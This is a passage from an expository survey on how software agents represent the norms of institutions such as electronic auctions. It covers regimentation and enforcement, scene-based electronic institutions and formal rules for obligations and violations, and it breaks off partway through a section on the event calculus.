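# Norm models and normative systems: how an agent represents the norms of the institutions it operates in

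## Norms, institutions and what an agent needs to know about them

A software agent that buys goods for its owner in an unfamiliar online market works under rules that somebody else wrote. Its norm model represents which rules exist, which apply at the moment, and what follows from them. Research on norm models is part of the study of multi-agent systems, in which several independent programs interact, and it borrows heavily from law, sociology and philosophy.

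Suppose the market sells fish by a falling-price auction. A clock counts down from a high price, and the first buyer to send a stop signal takes the lot at the price showing. The agent needs to know the rules, such as that buyers may bid only up to their credit limit, but knowing the rules is not enough. It also needs to know what its own acts count as, because the same signal is a purchase while the clock is running and an invalid bid a second before it starts. It has to keep track of its duties, which change during the session (a buyer that wins a lot then owes money for it). And it needs some idea of what happens after a violation, which might be a blocked message, a penalty or an argument with the auctioneer.

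The example follows a real auction in Blanes, a fishing town on the Catalan coast. *Agent Mediated Auctions* (Noriega, 1999) describes the auction in detail, including the buttons on the buyers' remote controls.

### The basic terms

A norm is a standard that makes some behaviour obligatory, permitted or prohibited for some agents under some conditions. For example, "A buyer who wins a lot must pay for it" is a norm. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) takes from the philosopher von Wright a list of what a complete prescription has to specify: who must act, what they must do, in what circumstances, and whether the act is obligatory, permitted or prohibited. A program would need roughly the same fields to store a norm.

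Norms that require, permit or forbid behaviour are regulative norms. A constitutive norm makes one fact count as another within an institution. At Blanes, a long press on the remote control counts as taking the whole lot, and a short press counts as a wish to choose only some of the boxes. Two simultaneous presses count as a collision, and the lot goes back on sale at a price 20 per cent higher. None of these rules forbids anything, so constitutive norms fit the definition of a norm only loosely. They matter because regulative norms build on them. The press counts as a purchase, and the purchase creates the debt. An agent that misunderstands what a press counts as can obey every prohibition in the market and still buy ten boxes of shrimp it did not want.

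An institution, such as the fish market, is a set of roles, norms and procedures within which agents interact and certain acts have recognised effects. In *Modeling Agent Institutions*, Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues add that an institution of this kind is open, meaning that its designers do not know in advance who will take part or with what goals, and cannot control how participants make decisions. The institution is also distinct from the company that runs it, although people commonly use the same word for both, as Noriega acknowledges in a later paper. If the fishermen's guild at Blanes handed the hall to a new operator who kept every convention, the institution would be the same.

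"Normative system" is a wider term than "institution" and means a body of norms together with the means of applying and changing them. Institutions are one kind of normative system, and tax law is another. Tax law also applies in the fish market, where every sale carries value-added tax. Writers disagree about whether a normative system includes the agents. Jones and Carmo defined it as a set of agents whose interactions are norm-governed, but Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) object in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* that it does not contain the agents. Their usage is more convenient for norm models, which concern how an agent represents something outside itself.

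An agent's normative position is the set of obligations, permissions and prohibitions it has at a given moment. Two buyers under identical rules can have different positions, for example when only one has credit left and is therefore permitted to bid. Legal theorists also count other positions, including power, which is easily confused with permission. Andrighetto and colleagues borrow the example of a priest whose church forbids him to marry a certain couple. He still has the power to marry them, so if he performs the ceremony the couple are married, though he can be punished for it. Similarly, if a buyer agent bids 400 euros when its owner has forbidden it to go above 300, the market may well treat the sale as binding.

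Institutions secure compliance through regimentation or enforcement. Regimentation makes a violation impossible, for instance by blocking the message. The Blanes market regiments its credit rule by disabling a buyer's remote control once the buyer's credit runs out. Enforcement allows the violation to occur, then detects it and responds with a sanction or a repair. Sellers at Blanes must put fish of different quality into separate lots, but they can gain by cheating, because a few poor fish in a good box will sell at the good price. A member of staff inspects and tags every box. The auctioneer can split a suspicious lot at the moment of sale, and a buyer who finds bad fish later can return them. Each later check takes the market more time and does more harm to the seller's price and reputation. Noriega concedes that a determined seller can still evade every check.

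Regimentation suits prohibitions much better than obligations. Software can block a message, but as Andrighetto and colleagues point out, nobody can make an autonomous agent perform an action it has decided against, so a duty to pay needs an incentive. They also argue that it makes little sense to speak of a norm where violation is impossible in any way. That seems too strict for present purposes, because Fornara and colleagues note that electronic markets may need full regimentation, and a buyer whose plan depends on a message the software will block needs to know about the block as much as about any fine.

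Much of the work on norm models assumes a BDI agent, a program with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. A BDI buyer might believe that hake is selling at around 900 pesetas a kilogram, desire twenty kilograms of it, and intend to stop the clock at 850. A norm has no obvious place among these. Andrighetto and colleagues remark that BDI models contain no social attitudes of their own, so the designer must decide where to represent the duty to pay.

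### Written rules, institutional state and norm model

People who talk about an agent "knowing the rules" often confuse the written rules, the institutional state and the agent's norm model. The written rules are text or code and rarely change. The institutional state is the institution's record, at a given moment, of what participants have said and done and which norms apply to whom. In an auction, it changes with every bid. Both belong to the institution, which De Vos (2025), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, defines as a set of rules that classify acts as correct or incorrect, attach obligations and sanctions to them, and keep a record in an internal state. The norm model belongs to the agent and may not match either.

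The credit rule at Blanes shows how an agent's count of its remaining credit can differ from the market's record. In Noriega's illustration, a buyer has a credit line of 500,000 pesetas and has spent 450,000, so the remote control works only for lots worth up to 50,000. Suppose the buyer is a software agent that meant to take two boxes from a lot earlier in the session but held its signal too long, so the market booked the whole lot. The agent now thinks it has 100,000 pesetas left, when the market's record shows 50,000. It can't easily notice the error because the display boards in the hall don't show what each buyer has spent so far. When a lot worth 80,000 comes up, the agent sends its stop signal, which has no effect because the lot exceeds its recorded credit.

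The agent has the written rule right but is wrong about the state, so its norm model contains a permission to bid that the agent does not have. It can learn little from the silence, since a faulty device behaves exactly like one without credit, and Noriega stresses that it is up to the buyer to notice the problem and speak up.

Under a further rule, if a blocked buyer asks for a credit update during the bidding round and has no credit penalty on record, the market grants the update and sells the lot again by voice. An agent whose norm model lacks this rule gives up the lot when it could still have had it. Unlike the earlier mistake, which was about the state, this one is about the rules, so better bookkeeping would not fix it.

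Even an agent with both of these right cannot be sure of the outcome. Noriega words the rule in definite terms (the update "is granted"), but in practice the auctioneer may ignore the request, depending on how often the buyer has asked before, the buyer's standing and the pace of the sale. The market boss can also overrule the auctioneer for non-financial reasons. So the text of a rule is evidence of what the institution will do, but sometimes not very strong evidence.

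The institution's designers face the reverse difficulty, because they cannot inspect what an agent knows. Andrighetto and colleagues list as an open problem how to deal, under that limitation, with agents that are unaware of a norm. An institution may hold a participant responsible for breaking a rule that participant did not know about. A designer might reasonably want to treat that case differently from deliberate cheating, but the two can look identical from the outside.

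### Two ambiguous terms

Researchers use "norm" both for rules that an authority issues and for expectations that a group shares. Andrighetto and colleagues report that Tuomela and Bonnevier-Tuomela call the first r-norms and the second s-norms. R-norms come from a legislature, a platform operator, a chosen leader or another body entitled to act for the group, while s-norms arise from mutual beliefs about how to handle a situation. The two kinds interact. The credit-update rule at Blanes is an r-norm, but when the auctioneer holds frequent requests against a buyer, he may be applying an expectation that isn't in any rulebook. From here on, "norm" covers both kinds, with the kind specified where the difference matters. It does not cover the statistical sense of an average or what most people do.

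The phrase "norm model" also has another meaning. Boella and colleagues, summarising work by López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, mention the lack of a "canonical model of norms", meaning a standard formal account of what a norm is that programmers could implement. Such an account is a template for writing norms down, and it could exist without any agent having beliefs about the rules of a particular market. Below, "norm model" always means an agent's own representation of norms.

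### Where the ideas came from

The idea of constitutive norms predates its use in computing. In *Two Concepts of Rules*, Rawls (1955) separated justifying a practice from justifying a particular action that falls under it. Why a market should treat a signal as binding is a question about the practice, whereas a particular buyer must pay for a lot simply because the practice exists. Morawetz quotes Rawls's definition of a practice as an activity "specified by a system of rules which defines offices, roles, moves, penalties" and the like. In the usual example, baseball, anyone can throw a ball and run, but nobody can steal a base until there are rules under which running counts as stealing one. Boella and colleagues report that Searle argued in 1995 that constitutive norms build social reality in general. For example, coins once counted as money, then certain people's promissory notes did too,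 and today most money is data in a computer.

Computer scientists took up norms for more practical reasons. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) consider a planned building at Stanford with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. One programmer could not write code for all of them, but if everyone wrote whatever they liked, the robots would have to negotiate at every near-collision. They propose fixing some laws in advance, which every programmer obeys and may assume the others obey. For example, if all robots keep to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without having to negotiate.

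Such laws can force agents to take longer routes, as Shoham and Tennenholtz showed for robots on a square grid with n rows and n columns. Their first traffic law sends every robot along one fixed loop through all n² cells. Robots never collide, and each reaches its target in a number of steps that grows with n². But on a 20-by-20 grid, a robot whose target is one cell behind it has to make 399 moves. A second law, for robots that can sense their immediate neighbours, lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the first, with priority rules at the junctions, and allows much more efficient routes. Finding a useful law automatically is NP-complete in the general model, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows.

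The robots in this scheme need no norm model, because the programmer knows the law and writes only programs that conform to it. The scheme therefore depends on programmers obeying the law. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that this obedience is doubtful when each agent has a different designer, because obeying a given law may be irrational for some designers.

Markets contain many agents with different designers. Noriega's doctoral thesis, *Agent Mediated Auctions* (1997, printed as a book in 1999), handles this by building the constraints into the institution. It turns the Blanes auction into a formal model and then into running software, with defined roles, scenes (separate activities, each with its own protocol) and governors (programs that hold each participant to the protocol). The auction therefore runs properly even if a buyer's programmer is selfish or careless. De Vos traces this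 way of building electronic institutions back to the thesis.

By 2006 there was enough work of this kind to need a common name, and Boella and colleagues defined a normative multi-agent system as a multi-agent system together with normative systems, in which the agents can decide whether to follow the explicitly represented norms, and the normative systems specify how and how far the agents can modify them. This excludes the traffic laws, which the robots can neither break nor change. A later definition, which Fornara and colleagues adopt, instead lists mechanisms to represent, communicate, create, modify and enforce norms, to deliberate about them, and to detect when they are violated or fulfilled. Andrighetto and colleagues add a third definition, drawn from social science, in which norms are restrictions on patterns of behaviour that agents pass on to one another. Such norms must be followable,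 meaning that an agent is physically able both to comply and not to comply, so a perfectly regimented rule would not qualify.

The phrase "explicitly represented" in the 2006 definition is important for norm models, but the definition does not specify where the norms must be represented. Andrighetto and colleagues distinguish a strong interpretation, in which both the agents and the system hold the norms as declarative statements, from a weak one, in which the norms need only appear in the specification of the system as a whole. They report an argument for the strong interpretation, that otherwise any software requirement could pass for a norm, but allow that the weak one sometimes suits questions about whether a system complies. Under the weak interpretation, an agent need not have a norm model. It could enter a regimented market knowing nothing and learn by trial and error which messages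 the software blocks. Like the buyer with the dead remote control, it would have trouble telling a rule from a malfunction.

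## How an institution structures interaction: roles, scenes and permitted messages

Electronic institutions are formally specified institutions run by software that mediates what the participants say. The specification is precise enough for a programmer to build an agent from it, so the agent does not have to discover the rules by trial and error. One influential design, from the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute near Barcelona, grew out of Noriega's fish market.

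*An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions*, by Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, divides a specification into four parts. The dialogical framework defines a shared language and a list of roles. The scenes contain the protocols for each activity, the performative structure connects the scenes in a network, and normative rules attach obligations to what agents have said. The running example is a double auction, in which buyers and sellers submit offers during the same period and the market matches the offers afterwards.

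### The shared language and the roles

Every message in this design has the form

ι(speaker, hearer, φ, t)

where ι is a word such as "request" or "promise" that marks the kind of act, φ is the content and t is the time. A message treated as an act in this way is an illocution. To fill in the form, agents need a common vocabulary, a language for the content, an agreed list of act words and a list of roles. In the double auction, the content language is Prolog (a logic programming language) and the only act words are "inform", "failure" and "request".

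A seller's offer is sent as an "inform" message, and it counts as an offer because of its place in the protocol. Fornara and colleagues point out that the words for communicative acts have no social meaning of their own in this design, so any commitment has to come from how the designer wrote the scene. An agent that relied on the everyday meaning of "promise" could therefore be wrong about what it had committed itself to.

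Roles let the designer write rules without knowing which agents will join. In *Engineering Open Environments with Electronic Institutions*, Arcos, Esteva and colleagues (2004) want all agents in a role to have the same rights, duties and opportunities. They separate internal roles, which only the institution's own programs may play, from external roles, which are for everyone else. The double auction has one internal role, the trade manager, and three external roles, trader, buyer and seller. No agent can be both trade manager and trader, but any agent authorised as a trader may also act as a buyer or a seller.

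### A scene as a graph

The protocol of a scene is a directed graph whose nodes are the states of the conversation. Each edge carries either an illocution scheme or a time-out. An illocution scheme is a message with blanks. The speaker, the hearer and the time must be blank so that any group of agents can use the scene, and parts of the content may be blank too. The scene moves along an edge when an agent sends a message that fits the edge's scheme, or when the edge's time-out expires.

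In full, a scene is a tuple

s = ⟨R, DF, W, w₀, W_f, (WA_r), (WE_r), Θ, λ, min, Max⟩

R is the set of roles in the scene, and DF is the part of the dialogical framework that the scene uses. W is the set of states, with w₀ the initial state and W_f the final ones. For each role r, WA_r contains the states at which an agent in that role may enter the scene, and WE_r contains those at which it may leave. Θ is the set of edges, and λ gives each edge its label and any constraints. The functions min and Max give the minimum and maximum number of agents allowed in each role.

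The trading itself takes place in a scene called the trade room, which has four states and the following edges.

| From | To | What moves the scene along |
|---|---|---|
| w0 | w1 | A seller sends the trade manager an offer, or a buyer sends it a demand |
| w1 | w1 | Further offers and demands |
| w0 | w3 | A time-out, if nobody has made an offer |
| w1 | w3 | A time-out, which closes the bidding |
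| w3 | w2 | The trade manager announces the contracts to everyone |

At w3 the trade manager matches offers with demands, and w2 is the final state. The scene has exactly one trade manager and no limit on the number of buyers or sellers. Buyers and sellers may enter at w0 or w1 but leave only at w0 or w2. So once anyone has made an offer, everybody in the room has to stay until the trade manager announces the contracts.

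A buyer may have trouble telling whether this has happened. Offers and demands go only to the trade manager, and Fornara and colleagues explain that an agent in this design perceives only the messages addressed to it. The buyer therefore sees none of the other bids before the announcement. It does not know whether it is still free to leave unless its governor (the institution's program that carries messages to and from the buyer) reports the change of state. Even if the buyer's norm model contains the entire graph, it can be wrong about which node the scene has reached.

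### How earlier messages constrain later ones

When an agent sends a message, its values fill the blanks in the scheme, and the institution stores them as the context of the scene. Constraints on later edges can refer to these values. In an English auction, for example, a constraint can require each bid to exceed the last one. After a bid of 310, the institution rejects a bid of 305, even if it has the right form and comes from an agent in the right role.

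*Norm Consistency in Electronic Institutions* (Esteva, Vasconcelos and colleagues) gives a notation for rules that refer to earlier values, in which !x means the last value that x took. The English auction rule that each bid must exceed the last is then written x > !x. Other operators collect all the values that x has taken between two states of the scene, or only those from the last few passes between them, so a rule can depend on a long stretch of the conversation. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues), which describes the software that runs these specifications, mentions a variant of the double auction in which buyers may accept only the lowest offer of the round.

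A constraint can also be much simpler. In a session that Arcos and colleagues recorded, a buyer called BIGWire tried to submit a demand for 0 units at 18 euros. The message fitted the scheme for a demand but broke a constraint, so the institution rejected it, and BIGWire's governor told it that the action had failed. This is more informative than the dead remote control at Blanes, because the buyer knows that its message arrived and had no effect. It would still need to know the constraint to work out what to change.

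### Moving between scenes

Agents move between scenes through transitions, which the designers treat as a special kind of scene. An agent leaves one scene, waits in a transition, and enters another, possibly in a different role. Each connecting arc has a label specifying which roles may follow it, and can carry further conditions.

At an Or transition, agents choose which scene to enter next. At an And transition, they must wait for one another before going on to different scenes in parallel. An And transition would suit a market where a buyer and a seller must both arrive before the buyer goes to a payment scene and the seller to a delivery scene. A late seller can then hold up a buyer that arrived on time and complied with every norm.

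Several copies of a scene may be running at once, so each arc leading into a scene also has a type. The type determines whether an agent following the arc joins one, some or all of the running copies, or starts a new one.

In the double auction, a trader enters through a scene called the root and goes on to the meeting room, where it registers the goods it wants to buy or sell. When enough traders are interested in the same commodity, the trade manager opens a trade room for it. The trader then passes through a transition and becomes a buyer or a seller. The new role immediately changes its normative position, because a seller may send offers but not demands, while a buyer may send demands but not offers. The market has one meeting room but can have many trade rooms. In the session that Arcos and colleagues show, one trade room had already finished after a sale with two buyers and two sellers,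 while in another the trade manager was waiting alone for others to arrive.

An agent can take part in several scenes at once, and some values carry over between them. Fornara and colleagues give the example of a trader negotiating in two rooms with a single credit variable, which changes whenever the trader commits to pay in either room. An agent that kept a separate account for each room would overestimate what it could still spend.

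The Barcelona group also built aBUILDER, a tool that loads a specification and generates the skeleton of an agent in Java. The skeleton can move between scenes, but its designer has to add the procedures that decide, for example, what to offer. This gives the agent part of a norm model with little effort, since the generated code already follows the permitted paths, but the agent has no explicit belief about why other paths are not permitted.

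### Treating all interaction as dialogue

The design assumes that everything relevant happens through messages, an assumption Arcos and colleagues call the dialogical stance. In *Communicating Open Systems*, d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues defend it with the example of chess. Players normally move pieces around a board, but they can also play by post or email, because the game only requires each player to communicate moves to the other. Similarly, a buyer in a fish auction commits itself by making a claim in front of the auctioneer, and the auctioneer's declaration that the lot is sold triggers the transfer of money.

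The assumption makes the institution much easier to build. Apart from agents entering, leaving and changing scenes, the software has only one kind of act to check and record. It can treat people and programs alike, and it does not need to know how either makes decisions. A list of permitted messages covers nearly everything an agent can do inside the institution.

The stance fits some cases poorly. Arcos and colleagues concede that it makes transitions somewhat artificial, since walking into another room is not naturally a speech act. They also assume that only messages from participants affect the shared environment, but a time-out changes the state of a scene when nobody has said anything. This exception is probably harmless, because a designer can treat the clock as another source of events.

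Connecting messages to the physical world is a more serious difficulty. d'Inverno and colleagues note that the terms in a message have to be anchored to real things, and Fornara and colleagues report that designers make this connection ad hoc for each vocabulary. They add that, in practice, a market needs contracts and similar arrangements outside the software to give its messages legal effect. An electronic version of the Blanes market could block the sale of each box of fish until the inspector sent a message stating its quality, but it could not verify that the inspector had looked at the fish.

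### Checking that agents can comply

Specifications of this size easily contain mistakes, some of which would trap honest agents. ISLANDER, the Barcelona group's graphical editor, lets a designer draw the roles, scenes and transitions and test them for structural faults. It checks that every element mentioned has a definition, that agents can reach each scene in each of its roles, and that they can always get from there to the exit. Within a scene, it checks that every state can be reached from the initial state and leads to a final one. It also checks that agents can reach the scenes where they would have to send the messages their obligations require.

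Reaching the right scene is not enough if another norm forbids the message, so Esteva and colleagues propose a stronger check in their paper on norm consistency. They use two kinds of norm. An integrity norm has the form

(certain messages occur ∧ certain conditions hold) → ⊥

where ⊥ stands for a violation. An obligation has the same left-hand side, but on the right it has further messages that agents must send later, with any conditions on them. The question is whether a specification allows at least one complete dialogue that contains no violation and leaves no obligation outstanding.

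Agents can repeat the same message at different times, so the number of possible dialogues is infinite. Esteva and colleagues therefore begin with dialogue schemes. They follow a path through a scene from its initial state to a final one and collect the labels on the edges, which gives a sequence of messages with blanks. They combine these sequences across scenes, in succession or interleaved. Then they look for values that fill the blanks and satisfy all the norms. If they find some, they have an example of a dialogue in which every agent complies.

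In its general form, this is theorem proving in first-order logic, which is semi-decidable, meaning a search may run forever when there is no proof to find. Esteva and colleagues avoid this by requiring every set in the vocabulary to be finite. The check then always ends with a correct answer, but in the worst case the computation required grows exponentially. With ten blanks and twenty possible values for each, there are about ten trillion combinations. They expected standard constraint programming techniques to make the search more efficient, but were still investigating how to automate it when they wrote.

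Requiring only one compliant dialogue is also a weak test. A market might require each buyer with a contract to pay and each seller with a contract to announce delivery, but forbid payment before the announcement and the announcement before payment. Nobody who makes a contract can obey all of these norms. If the protocol also allows a session to end without any contracts, the specification still passes, because none of the obligations arises in that session and it complies with every norm. The method examines dialogue schemes one at a time, so a careful designer could keep searching for a compliant dialogue that includes a sale. But an agent's programmer learns very little from a pass alone about whether a buyer can trade without breaking a norm.

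### Other designs

Scene graphs fix most of the structure before anyone arrives. Fornara and colleagues compare them with two frameworks that leave more of it open.

ANTE, developed at the University of Porto, is meant for electronic contracts. Agents may deal with one another however they like, and the institution does not monitor them. When something relevant to a contract happens, such as a delivery or a payment, an agent trusted by the institution reports it, and the report creates an institutional fact. Each new contract forms its own context, which inherits default norms from the context above it unless the parties override them. An agent therefore has no map of scenes to follow, but it needs to know which contracts it is party to and which defaults those contracts override. This flexibility leaves designers to ensure that the norms are correct without formal methods for analysing them.

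OCeAN, from Lugano, and its extension MANET organise activity into spaces that can contain other spaces, as a marketplace contains auctions. In both, an act without the necessary power is void, but an act that merely lacks permission takes effect and counts as a violation. In a plain scene graph, by contrast, a message takes effect only if it fits an edge. A designer who wants acts that are both valid and forbidden therefore has to put those norms elsewhere, for instance in the code of the institution's own agents.

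OCeAN can also derive, at any moment, a list of the acts that an agent is obliged, forbidden, permitted and empowered to perform. This list is very close to the agent's normative position, and an agent with access to it could copy it into its norm model. The checks before execution are weaker than ISLANDER's because all of OCeAN's norms depend on time, which makes contradictions harder to find in advance. An early prototype of an English auction slowed down badly as the number of agents and concepts grew, and its developers switched to standard Semantic Web languages.

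Organisational models, such as OperA and MOISE+, put more weight on who does the work and what it is for. Fornara and colleagues say that institutions are concerned with what can be done and organisations with who does it. In practice, the difference is smaller. OMNI, a model derived from Virginia Dignum's OperA, also divides activity into scenes with norms, but builds each scene around a collective goal. D'Inverno and colleagues say that MOISE+ resembles their own work because both combine a conceptual model with a modelling language and software that supports the agents' interactions.

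The Barcelona model does not represent agents' goals. This keeps it neutral between participants who want different things, which is an advantage in a market. But it gives an agent only a list of permitted moves, with no statement of what the scene is supposed to achieve. This seems like a significant omission in a company, where an agent may have to interpret an unclear instruction by considering the instruction's purpose.

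### Are scenes too rigid?

People rarely organise their everyday interactions into scenes. In *Softening electronic institutions to support natural interaction*, Murray-Rust, Papapanagiotou and Robertson (2015) argue that electronic institutions require too much of human participants, who must discover that an interaction is happening, commit to it as specified, learn the institution's language, and fit each message to the current state. These requirements may be reasonable for a fish auction, but they are excessive for people deciding where to have dinner.

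The proposed "shadow institutions" run alongside an existing social network and have no control over what people post. A program monitors the messages, translates the ones it recognises into moves in a formal protocol, and ignores the rest. In the dinner example, somebody asks an account called mealbot to organise a meal, and mealbot replies with a hashtag. People then chat as usual. A message such as "I'm in" counts as signing up, and a suggestion of a place and a time counts as a vote. When the organiser asks for a decision, the program chooses a restaurant and notifies everyone who showed interest. This approach relies almost entirely on constitutive rather than regulative norms.

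Since the protocol expects only a few kinds of move, Murray-Rust and colleagues think that simple text patterns can often recognise them. They admit that the patterns are brittle. For example, one pattern closes the vote when a message contains "enough" or "call it", so "not enough people yet" would match it. The organiser in their sample conversation writes "lets make a decision", which contains neither phrase. They suggest that people could tag their messages, or that the program could ask when it is unsure. They built working versions for group meals, shared taxis and the pooling of personal data, but reported no field trials, so the paper gives no evidence of how often the program would misread real users' messages.

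A shadow institution also cannot regiment anything. It could warn a buyer at Blanes that a bid exceeded the buyer's credit, but could not stop the bid. Murray-Rust and colleagues do not offer it as a replacement for electronic institutions, and they expect it to work best in groups that already trust one another, such as colleagues who sell things on a departmental mailing list. Their objection is convincing for such groups, but much less so for a market where strangers owe each other money, because the restrictions are a large part of why participants come.

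The softer design can also leave participants unaware that they are in an institution. In an ordinary electronic institution, an agent has chosen to enter and can read the protocol first. By the end of the dinner example, the organiser may be the only person who realises that an institution was involved. The others have voted and joined a guest list under rules that appear only in the organiser's norm model.

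## How an institution records which norms are in force

A scene graph determines which message may come next, but some norms depend on facts that the graph leaves out. For example, a protocol may let agents leave an auction room at any point, although a buyer should not leave before paying. García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues use this case in *A Distributed Architecture for Norm-Aware Agent Societies* to motivate adding a second layer to the Barcelona design. The layer is an explicit record of every agent's obligations, permissions and prohibitions, with rules that update the record as agents talk.

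### The institutional state as a set of facts

In their design the institutional state, written Δ, is a finite set of facts. Five kinds do most of the work.

| Fact | What it records |
|---|---|
| att(s, w, I) | An agent tried to send message I at state w of scene s |
| utt(s, w, I) | The institution accepted message I at that point |
| obl(S, W, I) | An agent ought to send message I at that point |
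| per(S, W, I) | An agent may send message I at that point |
| prh(S, W, I) | An agent must not send message I at that point |

Attempted and accepted messages are particular events, so all their blanks have values. Messages inside norms can leave some blanks unfilled, which lets a single prohibition cover requests sent at any time. Δ also contains attributes, such as an agent's credit, and numerical constraints on the blanks, such as Price ≥ 1200.

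Because the institution distinguishes attempted messages from accepted ones, external agents can send any message. The institution then decides whether to accept it, discard it or punish the sender.

It decides by means of rules of the form

conditions ⇝ updates

where ⊕ adds a fact and ⊖ removes one. At regular intervals an institutional agent (a program belonging to the institution) finds every way in which the conditions match the current state, and makes all the resulting updates to produce the next state. The most basic rule turns permitted attempts into accepted messages:

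per(S, W, I) ∧ att(S, W, I) ⇝ ⊕utt(S, W, I) ∧ ⊖att(S, W, I)

### A car sale, state by state

In García-Camino and colleagues' example, agent ag4 offers agent ag3 a car for 1200, and ag3 has 3000 in credit. The state at step 4 below comes from their paper. The other steps show how rules like theirs would lead to that state and continue from it.

| Step | What happens | Change to the institutional state | Buyer's credit |
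|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The seller makes an offer at time 10 | Adds an accepted message, offer(car, 1200) | 3000 |
| 2 | The buyer replies at time 13 | Adds an attempted message, buy(car, 1200) | 3000 |
| 3 | The institution accepts the reply | Turns the attempt into an accepted message | 3000 |
| 4 | The sale creates a debt | Adds an obligation to pay and a prohibition on asking to leave | 3000 |
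| 5 | The buyer asks to leave the payment scene | Adds an attempted message, leave | 3000 |
| 6 | The institution fines the buyer | Removes the attempt and reduces the credit | 2700 |

The obligation at step 4 consists of a norm and some constraints:

obl(payment, w4, inform(ag3, payer, ag4, payee, pay(Price), T1))

1200 ≤ Price, Price ≤ 1200, 13 < T1

Together the first two constraints fix the price at exactly 1200, and the third puts the payment after the acceptance. The prohibition applies at an earlier point in the payment scene:

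prh(payment, w2, ask(ag3, payer, X, adm, leave, T2))

If A stands for the sender of message I, the rule behind step 6 is

att(S, W, I) ∧ prh(S, W, I) ∧ oav(A, credit, C) ⇝ ⊖oav(A, credit, C) ∧ ⊕oav(A, credit, C − C/10) ∧ ⊖att(S, W, I)

where oav(A, credit, C) means that A has credit C. The printed rule lacks the third condition, but without it nothing supplies a value for C. The fine is a tenth of the buyer's credit, not of the price, so it comes to 300 and leaves the debt of 1200 as it was. The rule also deletes the request without accepting it, so the buyer has paid 300 and is still in the room. This combines enforcement with regimentation, since the institution punishes the attempt and blocks the act as well.

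### Relations between norms as design choices

Many deontic logics (logics of obligation and permission) have fixed principles about how norms relate, for instance that whatever is obligatory is also permitted. García-Camino and colleagues leave such relations to the designer, who can write them as further rules. The principle just mentioned becomes

obl(S, W, I) ⇝ ⊕per(S, W, I)

If a designer forgot this rule, the buyer could be unable to pay. The institution accepts only permitted messages, so it would not accept a payment that the buyer had no permission to make.

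Suppose next that everyone has a general permission to leave the payment scene, but this buyer is individually prohibited from leaving. Under the basic acceptance rule and the fine rule, the buyer pays 300 and leaves, so the prohibition works like an exit fee. If the designer adds the condition ¬prh(S, W, I) to the acceptance rule, the buyer still pays 300 but stays.

A message can also be both obligatory and prohibited. For example, the market might freeze all payments by a buyer who already owes one. García-Camino and colleagues give three rules that apply when an agent attempts to send such a message. The first gives the prohibition precedence by removing the attempt, and the second gives the obligation precedence by accepting the message. The third adds an exception to the state for the institution to handle separately.

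The first rule removes the buyer's attempt to pay but not the obligation, so the buyer still owes money it has no way to pay. Under the second rule the payment goes through, but if the fine rule is also in force, the buyer loses a tenth of its credit for making a payment it owed. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt take a stricter position in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, where they say that a specification should never oblige and forbid the same act at the same time. That is the better aim for a designer, although a market whose rules accumulate over years will probably need the exception rule too.

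### Counts-as in the record

When an institution turns an attempt into an accepted message, it applies a constitutive norm. In *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power* (1996), Jones and Sergot write such norms as

A ⇒ₛ B

meaning that A counts as B in institution s. A and B can be acts or states of affairs. The relation implies a weaker conditional:

(A ⇒ₛ B) → Dₛ(A → B)

Dₛ means "according to the constraints of institution s", so the second formula means that, according to s, B is the case whenever A is. This implies nothing about any other institution. For example, a raised hand can be a bid in the auction room but a greeting in the street outside.

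Power is a special case of the relation. Artikis and colleagues explain that banging a mallet on the table closes a meeting only if the person banging it has the power to close the meeting. They call an act valid if the agent had the power to perform it at the time.

Institutions also use counts-as rules to classify behaviour as a violation. In a railway example from *On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Aştefănoaei, Dastani and colleagues, 2009), being on the platform without a ticket counts as a violation. The passenger's situation is a brute fact, meaning a fact about the environment, and the violation is an institutional fact. Sanction rules lead from institutional facts to brute facts, in this case from the violation to a fine of 25 euros. For boarding the train without a ticket, the software instead checks the state that the action would produce and refuses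 to carry it out.

### The life of one obligation

The car sale has no deadline, which weakens the buyer's duty to pay, because the buyer can always truthfully claim that it will pay later. In *Constraint Rule-based Programming of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, which develops the rule language further, García-Camino and colleagues observe that an institution can sanction a failure to act only if it has set a deadline. The designer could set one by adding the constraint T1 ≤ 20.

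The obligation becomes active at time 14, after the acceptance. Hashmi, Governatori and Wynn, in *Modeling Obligations with Event-Calculus*, define what can happen next. Payment is an achievement obligation, which the agent fulfils by doing the required thing at least once while the obligation is in force. If o is the payment and the obligation is in force from time n to time m, the buyer violates it if and only if

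for every k with n ≤ k ≤ m, o ∉ State(k)

where State(k) is the set of things that are true at time k. Here n is 14 and m is 20. A payment at 17 fulfils the obligation, and if no payment arrives, the institution can establish the violation only once time 20 has passed. The ban on asking to leave is a maintenance obligation, which the buyer has to satisfy at every moment. A single request violates it, and the institution needs no deadline to detect this.

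The designer must also decide whether the debt survives a missed deadline. Hashmi and colleagues call an obligation perdurant if it stays in force after it is violated. If the debt is perdurant, the buyer owes both the price and any penalty. Otherwise, the debt lapses at time 20. They also distinguish obligations that an agent can fulfil in advance from those it can't, which matters to a buyer who paid a deposit before the sale.

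An obligation can also end without being fulfilled or violated, for example if the seller withdraws the car at time 16. But in García-Camino and colleagues' system, every norm, even a fulfilled obligation, stays in the state until a rule deletes it. A deleted obligation may also return, because the accepted message "buy" is still in Δ. A rule that creates a debt whenever Δ contains such a message will create the same debt again in the next round, unless its conditions also require that the buyer has not yet paid.

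The institution also needs a rule for how time advances. One sample clock advances only when an agent attempts to send a message. If all the agents stay silent, the time never reaches 20 and the buyer is never late. To handle silence, one of the institution's programs waits for a set period and then records a time-out.

### Deriving the state from a history of events

Artikis and colleagues keep a dated list of events and calculate the state from it. They use the event calculus, a logical formalism in which a fluent is a property whose value can change over time. The central axiom is

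holdsAt(F = V, t₂) ← t₁ < t₂, happens(E, t₁), initiates(E, F = V, t₁), not broken(F = V, t₁, t₂)

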